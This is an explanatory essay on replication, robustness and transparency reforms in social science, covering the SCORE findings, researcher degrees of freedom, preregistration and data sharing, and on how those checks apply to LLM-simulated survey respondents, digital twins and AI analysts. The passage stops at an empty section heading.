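# Replication and transparency norms in social science as a model for checking AI-generated research findings

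## What it means to check a finding, and how AI-simulated studies are made

Replication in the social sciences means testing a published finding again to see whether it holds. Under transparency norms, researchers share their data, publish their analysis code and put their plans on record before the results come in, so that other people can do this testing. Both have received much attention since 2011, when psychologists and researchers in neighbouring fields began to learn how many findings in their journals did not hold up.

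Large language models are programs trained on huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers now use them to answer questionnaires in place of people, to act out whole communities, and to analyse data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (Cummins, 2025) notes that the companies Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics market synthetic survey respondents. Such results are quick and cheap to produce, but it is much less clear whether outsiders can check them with the tools that social scientists built for human studies.

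### One experiment, three checks

A very small survey experiment shows what checking involves. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, began asking whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", with the phrase chosen at random for each respondent. Both phrases generally refer to the same type of policy, but the answers are very different. In 2014, according to AP-NORC's *Inequality* (2015), 62% of Americans thought the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, and 19% thought it spent too little on welfare.

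The gap of 43 percentage points is the effect size, which is how much the outcome differs between the groups. (To compare studies, researchers often convert effects to a common unit such as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers.) Statistical significance concerns whether luck in who got which phrase could have produced the gap. The usual measure is the p-value, which is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The 2014 experiment had 2,457 respondents. If half of them got each phrase, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about two points, and the observed gap is more than twenty times that.

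A statistically significant effect can be small. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. For example, with 1,000 people in each group, a difference between 51% and 50% gives a p-value of about 0.65, which is far from significant. With 100,000 in each group, the same difference gives a p-value below 0.00001. Few survey researchers can afford 200,000 respondents, but simulating that many costs only the price of the computing, so we can learn very little about a simulated result from its significance alone.

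Someone could check the welfare finding in three ways. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates these checks, which researchers had long conflated and named inconsistently.

Reproducibility means getting the reported result again from the same data and analysis. Here a checker would download the 2014 answers, count them the way AP-NORC did, and see whether the results are again 62% and 19%.

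Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses. An analyst could count the "too much" answers instead of the "too little" ones, which gives 49% for welfare and 12% for assistance to the poor, a gap of 37 points. Scoring the three answers from 1 to 3 and comparing averages gives a gap of about 0.8, where the largest possible gap is 2. An analyst might also drop the people who gave no answer, or adjust for party. The published percentages are enough to show that the finding holds under the first few of these choices.

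Replicability means getting a similar result when testing the same question on new data. The 2014 survey was a replication of the 1984 one, which had 943 respondents. Coppock and McClellan (2018) repeated the experiment in *Validating the Demographic, Political, Psychological, and Experimental Results*, using Lucid, a marketplace for online survey-takers. Their online appendix lists 1,811 people from Lucid in 2016 and 494 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, in 2010. The result was in the same direction each time.

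A replication has to ask the same question as the original study. *Majorities of Republicans say immigrants and refugees receive too much government welfare* reports that YouGov once split its respondents between "welfare" and "assistance" in a different set of questions, such as who most recipients are, and found no significant difference. That result limits how far the wording effect reaches, but it does not count as a failed replication because the questions were different.

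### Why one pass does not imply another

If an analyst had swapped the labels of the two groups in the code, everyone who ran it would get the same wrong answer, so the finding would be reproducible. If the experiment had used forty people and chance had put most of the conservatives in one group, the result would reproduce, and it might well be robust too, because every alternative analysis would use the same forty people. Only new data would expose the problem. An effect can also turn up in every new sample even though nobody can reproduce the original result, because the researcher has lost the data file.

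A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong, either. Coppock and McClellan repeated five experiments on Lucid and got similar results in four. The fifth tested whether corrections could dispel the rumour that the 2010 US health care reform had created "death panels", and its results did not match the original's. One explanation they consider is that the people or the times had changed between the two studies.

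The largest body of evidence on how the checks relate comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioural science papers of 2009 to 2018. About three-quarters of the papers they tried to reproduce were reproduced at least approximately, and about half of those they tried to replicate held up, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The same papers did not reliably pass both checks. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found correlations among reproducibility, robustness and replicability of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably off, because the teams chose claims for robustness testing partly by whether they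 had reproduced. Education had the highest estimated replicability of any field and the lowest reproducibility, while economics had the lowest replicability and nearly the highest reproducibility. The margins of error are wide, but these results show no sign that one check can substitute for another.

### How researchers make a silicon sample

A silicon sample is a dataset of answers that a language model generates to stand in for human respondents. The welfare experiment would be easy to simulate this way.

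The researcher starts by choosing a specific version of a model. A product name such as GPT-4o covers several versions, which can behave differently, so Cummins lists dated ones, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Each version also has a training cutoff, the date after which no new text went into its training data. The cutoff matters because of training leakage, where a study's materials or results were in the training data and the model may be able to give the right answer without simulating anybody. The welfare experiment is a poor test because its results have been in print for decades, so a 43-point gap in the simulated answers could come from a textbook.

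Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that developers of the largest commercial models usually publish the training cutoff but not the training data. The practical solution is to simulate studies that appeared after the cutoff. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) separately analyzed experiments that nobody had published or posted by the cutoff. The predictions still correlated strongly with the real effects, though across the whole archive the predicted effects were systematically too large.

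The settings come next, and temperature is the best known. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software draws one at random. Temperature changes the odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "too little" 60%, "about right" 30% and "too much" 10% at T = 1, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 52%, 33% and 16% at T = 1.5. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely candidate.

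Both ends of the temperature scale cause problems. Cummins found configurations that gave the same answer for the entire sample, mostly at temperature zero with no personal details in the prompt, and got some nonsensical answers at 1.5. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, may have a setting for reasoning effort instead of temperature.

Next the researcher writes the personas. A prompt is the text that the model receives, and a persona is the part that describes who is supposed to be answering, such as a 52-year-old woman in Ohio with a high-school education who votes Republican. The details can come from census tables or from real respondents. Cummins took 85 real people from a large psychology dataset and tried three levels of description: none, age and gender only, and a fuller list that included education, ethnicity, income and politics.

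The researcher adds the question after the persona. For the welfare experiment, the researcher would paste in the survey's own wording and choose the phrase at random, as with people. Unlike a person, the same persona can also get "welfare" in one call and "assistance to the poor" in another without the first affecting the second, because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the researcher includes it in the prompt. For a longer questionnaire, the researcher must also decide whether to send all the items at once, one scale at a time, or each item in its own call.

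The model replies in text, which the researcher has to turn into data, for example by coding "I'd say we spend too little" as a 3. Some replies fit no category, and sometimes the model refuses to give a rating. Cummins generated 21,420 simulated participants and had 21,153 left after removing those with refusals or other incomplete output. The overall loss was small, but in one configuration only about a fifth of the simulated participants had complete output. Cummins argues that a refusal is part of how a configuration performs, which seems right, because a researcher who drops refusals without saying so is reporting only on the personas for which the model gave usable answers.

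The researcher then uses ordinary statistics to compare the average answers under the two phrases, and calls the difference the simulated effect. If there is a human benchmark, meaning data from real people for judging the simulated answers, the researcher compares the simulated effect with the human one.

A configuration is one full set of these choices, and the number of possible configurations grows fast with each added choice. Cummins varied only four things and got 252 configurations, most of which a researcher could defend in print. Five models at four temperatures and four reasoning models at two levels of effort make 28 combinations. Three levels of personal detail and three ways of presenting the items multiply that to 252.

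### Three kinds of AI-generated finding

Silicon samples belong to the first kind, simulated respondents. Researchers usually use them to make claims about a population, such as how American adults would answer a question or react to a message. With a digital twin, researchers make a narrower and bolder claim about one real person. They give the model that person's past answers or interview, and it is supposed to predict how the same person would respond to something else. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published data in *Database Report: Twin-2K-500* for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. An advantage of twins is that researchers can check them by holding back some of a person's answers and comparing each one with the model's prediction.

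In simulated societies, language models control many interacting agents. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* traces this work from a sandbox town of 25 agents, who organised social events and formed relationships, to OASIS, a platform that runs up to a million agents on imitations of Reddit and X. The finding is a group pattern, such as polarisation, herding or the spread of a rumour, and the claim is that real groups would produce it under similar conditions. Believable individual agents are not enough to support that claim, because each agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt, so a small distortion in one reply can spread to others.

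Unlike AI-simulated studies, AI analysts work with real data. An AI analyst is an agent that writes and runs the analysis of a dataset, or repeats the analysis of a published paper. Its results are presented as evidence about the people in the dataset, just as a human analyst's would be, so all three checks keep their usual meaning. Robustness is the obvious worry. Aczel and colleagues, in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had at least five independent analysts rework the data behind each of 100 published studies, on the premise that the same data can support different justifiable analyses. An AI agent still has to choose among those analyses.

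### What the sample is a sample of

For simulated respondents and simulated societies the trouble starts earlier, with the data. Hullman and colleagues describe a human study as a way of probing a human data-generating process, which is whatever turns a question into answers among real people. A language model, in their account, is a black-box text generator: a string of text goes in and another comes out. The simulation draws its sample from the text generator. The error in a simulated result therefore has two parts:

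simulated result − truth about people = (simulated result − the model's long-run average) + (the model's long-run average − truth about people)

More calls to the model shrink the first part to almost nothing but don't change the second. If some configuration converged on a gap of 60 points in the welfare experiment, where the gap among people is 43, a million simulated respondents would still give 60, with a tiny margin of error and a very small p-value.

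Human samples can also be unrepresentative. People who take online surveys for money are not a cross-section of the country, and Coppock and McClellan would not generally use them to estimate what share of Americans holds an opinion. They still support using them in experiments, because a theory about adult Americans should usually apply to the adult Americans who take surveys on Lucid. Simulated respondents are not among the people such a theory is about, so a silicon sample can be connected to the population only through comparison with human data. Running the simulation again only tests whether the model's output is stable, so replicating a claim about people requires new answers from people.

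## The replication crisis: how weak findings were published and how many held up

A false positive is a statistically significant result for an effect that does not exist. With a significance threshold of 0.05, a researcher who runs one planned test for such an effect should get a false positive only 5% of the time. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that ordinary research practices could raise that rate substantially.

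"False-Positive Psychology" used real participants and a standard statistical method to test a hypothesis that has to be false, that listening to a song can make people younger. Students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental called "Kalimba", and then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040).

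Later in the article they reported the study again with everything they had left out. The study had included 34 students, not 20, and a third song. They had looked at the results after about every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked the students how old they felt, what the square root of 100 was and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award, so father's age was only one of many adjustments they could have made. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to about 11 months and was far from significant (p = 0.33).

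Simmons and colleagues coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for defensible choices in design and analysis that can change the result. They looked at how roughly 30 articles in one journal handled suspiciously fast reaction times. Some researchers discarded the fastest 2.5%, while others discarded times below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result.

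### How four choices turn 5% into 61%

Each test of a non-existent effect has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of k tests gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 9.8% for two tests, 23% for five and 51% for fourteen.

Real analyses overlap because they share participants, so Simmons and colleagues used a computer simulation instead of a formula. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples with no true effect and a baseline of 20 observations per group, then counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p below 0.05.

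| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| (a) Two related outcome measures: test either one, or their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Add 10 observations per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| (c) Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| (a) and (b) | 14.4% |
| (a), (b) and (c) | 30.9% |
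| All four | 60.7% |

The last figure is so high because the choices multiply. Three ways to score the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to compare the conditions make 72 possible analyses. Because these analyses overlap, they are equivalent to only about 18 independent tests, but that is enough to make a false positive more likely than not.

Testing the results repeatedly during data collection can greatly raise the false-positive rate, even without any other flexibility. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after every new one, up to 50, will get a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far.

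The 61% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms on an effect that does not exist. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. According to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical blog post from Replication Index, the article shook psychology because it suggested that most published results could be false positives.

### One test can be enough

Many researchers could truthfully reply that they had run only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this is a weak defence. They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the problems are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which would make sense if men are more ideological, or only among women, which would make sense if women are more sensitive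 to context.

Suppose the researcher looks at the data, sees a bigger difference among the men and tests only that. The researcher has run one test, but would have tested the women instead if they had shown the bigger difference. The chance of a false positive is therefore about 9.8%, the same as for someone who ran both tests. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result across all possible datasets, so it matters what the researcher would have done with the others.

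Gelman and Loken find the same problem in published work. One study linked men's arm circumference to their views on economic redistribution, with a stronger link among men of high socioeconomic status. For the American participants, this result was not significant when measured with the scale used in Denmark. It became significant after the researchers dropped two questions that had worked poorly in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that dropping them may have made perfect sense, but the decision still depended on the data.

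Researchers can do all of this without intending to cheat. Gelman and Loken regret the spread of the term "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one is significant) because it implies that researchers know they are doing it. Simmons and colleagues also blamed ambiguous decisions and a desire for significant results, not malice. The problem does the most harm in small, noisy studies of small effects, and is much smaller when effects are large and the data are plentiful and precise.

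### What journals left out

Flexibility would matter less if journals published every result. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (their statistical power) and a 5% false-positive rate, they will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If journals publish only those 125 results, 36% of the published findings are false, even though nobody did anything wrong.

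If the same researchers use the first three freedoms in the table, the number of false positives rises from 45 to 278, which is 30.9% of the 900 false hypotheses. Even if every true effect now also comes out significant, 74% of the published findings are false. Readers can't tell this because they never see the hundreds of tests that found nothing.

Selective publication also exaggerates real effects. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, only about 15% of such studies will reach significance, and every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true effect. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) finds clear evidence of this inflation and concludes that readers cannot trust published effect sizes even where they can be confident about the direction.

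There is good evidence of selection for significant results. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that SCORE researchers recorded every claim in 200 papers, whether or not it was significant. They estimate that 2,747 of the 3,066 claims, or 89.6%, were significant. Without selection, researchers could reach that rate only if nearly all their hypotheses were right and their studies almost never missed a true effect.

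### About half of the papers replicated

The first well-known large test came in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Only about a third replicated, according to a University of Basel note from the time. The group's paper used the word "reproducibility" in its title, but it tested replicability. Dolan (2026) observes in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that the wide attention after 2015 was on psychology, but SCORE found similar success rates in other fields.

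SCORE began in 2019 with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It mainly aimed to test whether people and machines could predict which findings would replicate, so it needed many real replications to check the predictions against. The team randomly selected 3,900 papers from 62 journals and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Research groups then took on the studies they had the skills and money to repeat, which made the final sample less random. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers.

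The replication groups used the original materials where they could. They put their plans through peer review, with an original author as a reviewer if one agreed, and filed the plans publicly before starting. The replications usually had larger samples than the originals, with a median of 545 against 206 in the papers where the team could compare effect sizes.

By the most common criterion, a significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. A paper with several claims counted in proportion to how many held up. The replication found no significant effect in 40.4% of papers and a significant effect with an opposing pattern in 9.7%. Of the individual claims, 55.1% replicated. In psychology, 49.0% of papers replicated, nearly the same as the overall rate.

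The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues measured them with the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of r is the share of the variation in one variable that is associated with the other, so a typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

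The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the results ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A hypothetical pair of studies with SCORE's median values shows how the criteria can disagree. The original has 206 people and r = 0.25, and the replication has 545 people and r = 0.10:

- The replication is significant in the same direction (p is about 0.02), so it succeeds by the usual criterion.
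- Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with its data, runs from 0.02 to 0.18. The original estimate of 0.25 lies outside, so the replication fails if the two are supposed to match.
- If we pool the two studies, the combined estimate is about 0.14 and highly significant, so the replication succeeds again.

SCORE's success rate was lowest under the second criterion (the interval) and highest under the third (pooling). Pooling makes success easier because the combined data include the original study, which was already positive. The interval criterion is strict, and counts a replication as a failure even if it finds a much stronger effect than the original did.

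López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulated data resembling SCORE's to test criteria for judging whether a finding has replicated. None was reliable at typical sample sizes, because one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information. When the reanalysis combined each pair and corrected for bias in the original, the estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. Depending on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs still showed an effect distinguishable from zero. Many of the apparent failures to replicate may therefore be real effects that are much smaller than first reported.

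People who run replication projects also make choices that can affect the rates they report. Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 projects and found that reported rates varied widely depending on the criterion used, even within a single project. For success rates based on overlapping confidence intervals, they found signs that more extreme figures were more likely to be reported. They found no overall trend towards better replicability over time.

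### The same data in other hands

For SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 researchers produced 504 reanalyses of 100 studies, at least five for each study. Each researcher received the original paper, its data and one claim to test in whatever way they thought best.

Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 of the original, measured in Cohen's d. That is a strict standard, since the median original effect was 0.43, and the figure rose to 57% when the tolerance was widened to 0.20. Agreement on the conclusions was higher, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the same conclusion as the original, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

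Every reanalyst upheld the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of upholding the claim, all five would have done so in about 22% of studies, so the disagreement was concentrated in some studies. Every reanalyst upheld the claim in nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies, perhaps because experiments leave the analyst fewer choices.

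Aczel and colleagues found no sign that the disagreements came from weak analysts or small datasets. Results varied about as much among reanalysts who rated their statistical expertise highly, and larger samples did not visibly reduce the disagreement. The figures may also understate the disagreement, because the team had to leave out papers whose data it could not get and removed those whose results had failed a reproducibility check. The reanalysts could also see how the original authors had done the analysis, which may have led some to copy it.

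### How much failure is normal

Tyner and colleagues point out that even when the people and the times have not changed, a replication can miss a real effect through bad luck in sampling or mistakes in carrying out the study. It can also be hard to decide what to keep the same. They ask how to repeat a 2009 study of political behaviour that showed President Obama to American participants. The replicators could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on a theory about why Obama mattered.

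SCORE's replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the original effects were probably exaggerated, and if the true effect were r = 0.10, a replication with a sample of 545 would miss it about 35% of the time. A result can also replicate because both studies share the same faulty measure, in which case the interpretation is still wrong.

Some decline was also inevitable because SCORE tested only positive results. A study is more likely to find a positive result if luck raised its estimate, and that luck does not carry over to a new sample. Bird argued in *Failed replications only to be expected* (2018) that psychology's failed replications need not amount to a crisis. The hypothetical field with 1,000 hypotheses partly supports this view. Even when its researchers behaved perfectly, 45 of its 125 published findings were false, so more than a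 third should fail to replicate.

In *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis* (2018), Fanelli argued that the evidence did not support the claim that growing problems make most published results unreliable. SCORE participants also disagree with the gloomiest readings. In Horizons' *Reproducibility isn’t everything*, Ilka Gleibs, who worked on the replications, says SCORE is a reason for optimism about social science.

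These replies explain a good deal, but not why effects also shrank in the robustness study, where the average fell from d = 0.73 in the original analyses to 0.49 in the reanalyses. Sampling luck cannot explain the drop, because everyone used the same data. Aczel and colleagues point out that the original authors leaned towards larger effects, the reanalysts leaned towards smaller ones, or both. The first possibility is what one would expect if researchers had used their degrees of freedom in the way Simmons and colleagues described.

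### Why no single indicator is enough

SCORE offers little hope that an easily checked sign of quality could replace the much more expensive work of repeating studies. The three checks do not predict one another well, and Abatayo and colleagues found that other possible signs of credibility do not help much either. The median absolute correlation between those signs and the three checks was 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation, although the strongest was 0.55. Predictions of replicability by people and machines did somewhat better, with a median correlation of 0.23 with the actual outcomes. The Center for Open Science concludes that no single indicator can establish whether a finding is credible.

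SCORE's rates also apply only to the kind of research it sampled. The replication study left out qualitative research and claims of no effect. Both the replication and robustness studies required a paper to draw its inference from "non-simulated human data", which could describe individuals, families, firms or other groups of people. This rule excludes silicon samples and simulated societies, so SCORE does not estimate how often their findings hold up.

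## The reforms since 2012 and the evidence on which of them worked

The papers SCORE examined came out between 2009 and 2018, when most of the reforms were new or rare. The Center for Open Science suggests that research published since then might hold up better, partly because journals now have stricter rules. That depends on whether the reforms work, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

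### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by posting a dated public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses online before they know the results. This is meant to limit researcher degrees of freedom. Nosek and colleagues argue in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2017) that people easily mistake an explanation they came up with after seeing the data for a prediction, because hindsight makes them think they expected the result.

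In Gelman and Loken's example of the maths test, a researcher who registers a statistical test among men and sticks to it lowers the chance of a false positive from 9.8% back to 5%. The researcher can still switch to the women, but anyone who compares the paper with the registration will notice.

This only works if the record is specific, and in economics it often isn't. The American Economic Association has run a registry for randomised experiments since 2013. Researchers have to fill in some basic fields, but they can choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out exactly which hypotheses they will test and how. About half attach one. Psychologists usually take preregistration to include such a plan, so the word can mean different things in the two fields.

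In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this difference to compare registration alone with registration with a detailed plan. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles, all those reporting randomised experiments that they could find in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 articles as preregistered, meaning that the researchers had registered before the trial ended. Of these, 44 had a plan and 39 did not.

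One of their methods was the caliper test, which compares the number of results just above the threshold for significance with the number just below. Without manipulation, the two numbers should be similar. An excess of results just above the threshold suggests that researchers manipulated their results to reach significance or that journals rejected results that fell short, though the test can't distinguish between these causes.

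Preregistration alone made no visible difference. The share of results on the significant side of the threshold was about two percentage points lower in preregistered articles, well within the range of chance (p = 0.449). Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones among preregistered experiments, and 1.67 times as likely among the rest.

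In psychology, some comparisons have found fewer positive results among preregistered studies than among ordinary ones, but others have not.

### Detailed pre-analysis plans

Plans did seem to matter. Among the preregistered experiments, the share of results just over the 5% threshold was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one.

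There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Brodeur and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they had not planned it in advance, and they found no difference at the looser 10% threshold. More seriously, when they included unregistered experiments, the caliper tests showed no significant advantage for articles with plans over articles with no registration. By the publication measure, registration without a plan looks worse than no registration (2.09 against 1.67). Registering seems unlikely to make researchers more selective, so a more likely explanation is that the groups contain different kinds of researchers or projects. If so, some of the apparent benefit of plans could have the same cause.

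About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and in eight articles none of the main estimates matched the registration. Many registrations were also too vague to rule much out. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" instead of "incidence of cardiac arrest" can later choose among dozens of measures. The vague registrations covered more of the published estimates than the specific ones did (74% against 68%), because almost anything can count as a health outcome. Checking compliance by counting matches would therefore favor vague registrations.

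However, specific wording on its own was not clearly associated with less p-hacking, so we don't know which part of a plan helps. Planning the sample size is one possibility. Where researchers had discussed statistical power in advance, significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones, compared with 1.77 times where they had not. But the caliper test showed no difference either.

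Brodeur and colleagues also wrote a plan for their own study, but they posted it after collecting the test results. They label the whole study exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted the plan before running any analysis, which is stricter than most researchers are about their own registrations.

### A paper about rigour that the journal retracted

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), which seemed to settle whether the reforms work but was later retracted. It reported a high replication rate for new findings from studies that used preregistration, large samples and open methods. The rate was 86% for 16 findings, according to a news report quoted in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, a mailing-list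 post. Other projects had reported rates between 30% and 70%. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote "False-Positive Psychology".

Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, objected that the project was originally designed to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them, not to measure replicability. They also found that the authors had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although the paper said they had. When the two critics asked, the authors still could not say a week later whether the analyses matched any preregistration, according to the blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023). The post suggests that Nosek's reputation may have made the reviewers less inclined to look for a preregistration themselves.

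The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice cited, among other things, "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" and outcome measures chosen by people who already knew the data. Jessica Hullman, an outside reviewer in the investigation, describes her work on it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). She looked for the preregistrations that the paper said also existed for the project's pilot studies and found only a handful. Two peer reviewers had complained before publication about the lack of detail on the pilots.

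The retraction leaves open whether the reforms raise replicability. Even with a perfect preregistration, the project could not have shown that they do, because it had no comparison group of studies done without them. The case does show how long a false claim of preregistration can persist among people who know the subject well. Outsiders could check the project's files because they were online, but doing so took months of unpaid work.

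Most papers will never get that much attention. In a reply to Hullman's post, Gelman points out that retraction is too rare and laborious to work at scale, and that many published papers have similar faults. The two also differ on what reform can do. Hullman concluded that advocates can do harm when they suggest that a few simple rituals produce solid science. Gelman thinks preregistration can improve good science but can't make bad science good, which fits the economics evidence reasonably well.

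### Registered Reports

For a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they run the study. Reviewers can criticise the design while there is still time to change it. If the editors accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. After the study, reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan.

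Registered Reports target publication bias as well as flexible analysis. The journal decides whether to publish before the results are known, so a significant result no longer helps the authors get published. An ordinary preregistration doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a null result or a researcher from leaving it unpublished.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 psychology Registered Reports they had found by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the Registered Reports.

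The ordinary rate, like the rate of significant claims in SCORE's papers, is too high to reflect fairly what researchers find. A rate of 44% is much more plausible. Studies with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about half of the hypotheses they tested were true.

Some of the gap probably comes from the kinds of studies people submit. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt, since the journal will publish the paper whatever the result. *Registered Reports*, an early case for the format, presented it partly as a way to encourage replications and negative results, which researchers otherwise had little incentive to produce. A format that attracts many replications of shaky findings will have fewer positive results even if nobody changes how they analyse data. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and call reduced bias a plausible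 factor. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary papers.

Even so, a gap of 52 percentage points could easily include a real effect after allowing for selection. There is nothing comparable for ordinary preregistration.

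### Sharing data and code

When researchers share their data and code, other people can test reproducibility and look for errors. SCORE measured how often this is possible in a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Data were available for 144 papers, or 24%. For another 38, the team could get the original sources, such as census records, and try to rebuild the dataset. The team had no data to test for the remaining 418 papers, about 70% of the sample.

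The team tested 143 of the 182 available datasets, covering 551 claims. A result counted as approximately reproduced if the effect was within 15% of the original or the p-value was within 0.05 of it. This is quite generous, because a p-value that moved from 0.04 to 0.08 would pass even though the result was no longer significant. The Center for Open Science gives these success rates:

| Papers tested | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
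|---|---|---|
| All 143 | 74% | 54% |
| Authors shared data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Team rebuilt the data from public sources | 38% | 11% |

Sharing may not have caused all of these differences. Careful researchers may be more willing to share, and their papers might have reproduced well anyway. Reproduction also succeeded more often for newer papers, for papers in economics and political science, and for papers in journals that required data sharing. A checker who has to rebuild a dataset also has more chances to make mistakes. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release on the study, notes that a reproduction can fail because of incomplete documentation, a different computing environment or an error by the checker, and that the causal question needs more research.

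Still, part of the benefit of sharing code hardly needs a causal study. A checker who has the code can look up any step that the paper leaves out, such as how the authors handled missing answers, instead of guessing. The proportion of SCORE's journals that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, according to WesternU.

Requiring researchers to share their files does not in itself improve their analysis. A researcher who runs 72 analyses can share the files for the one with the best result without mentioning the other 71, and that result will still reproduce.

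### Journals that rerun the code

Some journals have someone run the authors' code before publication to check that it produces the numbers in the paper. This catches missing files, code that no longer works and tables that the authors forgot to update. The authors then have to fix these problems before the journal will publish the paper.

Economics and political science are the best places to look for an effect, because their journals are more likely to require sharing and reproducibility checks. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, re-examined 110 articles from leading journals in the two fields and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. This is higher than SCORE's overall rates, but SCORE covered more fields, included less prominent journals and counted papers instead of claims. Journals that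 rerun code also require authors to share it, so the separate effect of rerunning is hard to measure.

The same project suggests that these policies have limits. Running the original code tests only the analysis that the authors chose. When the teams tried other reasonable analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The median effect was 99% of the original, so effects did not generally shrink, unlike in SCORE's reanalyses. But robustness did not correlate with data availability, and more experienced teams found lower robustness.

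### Specification curves

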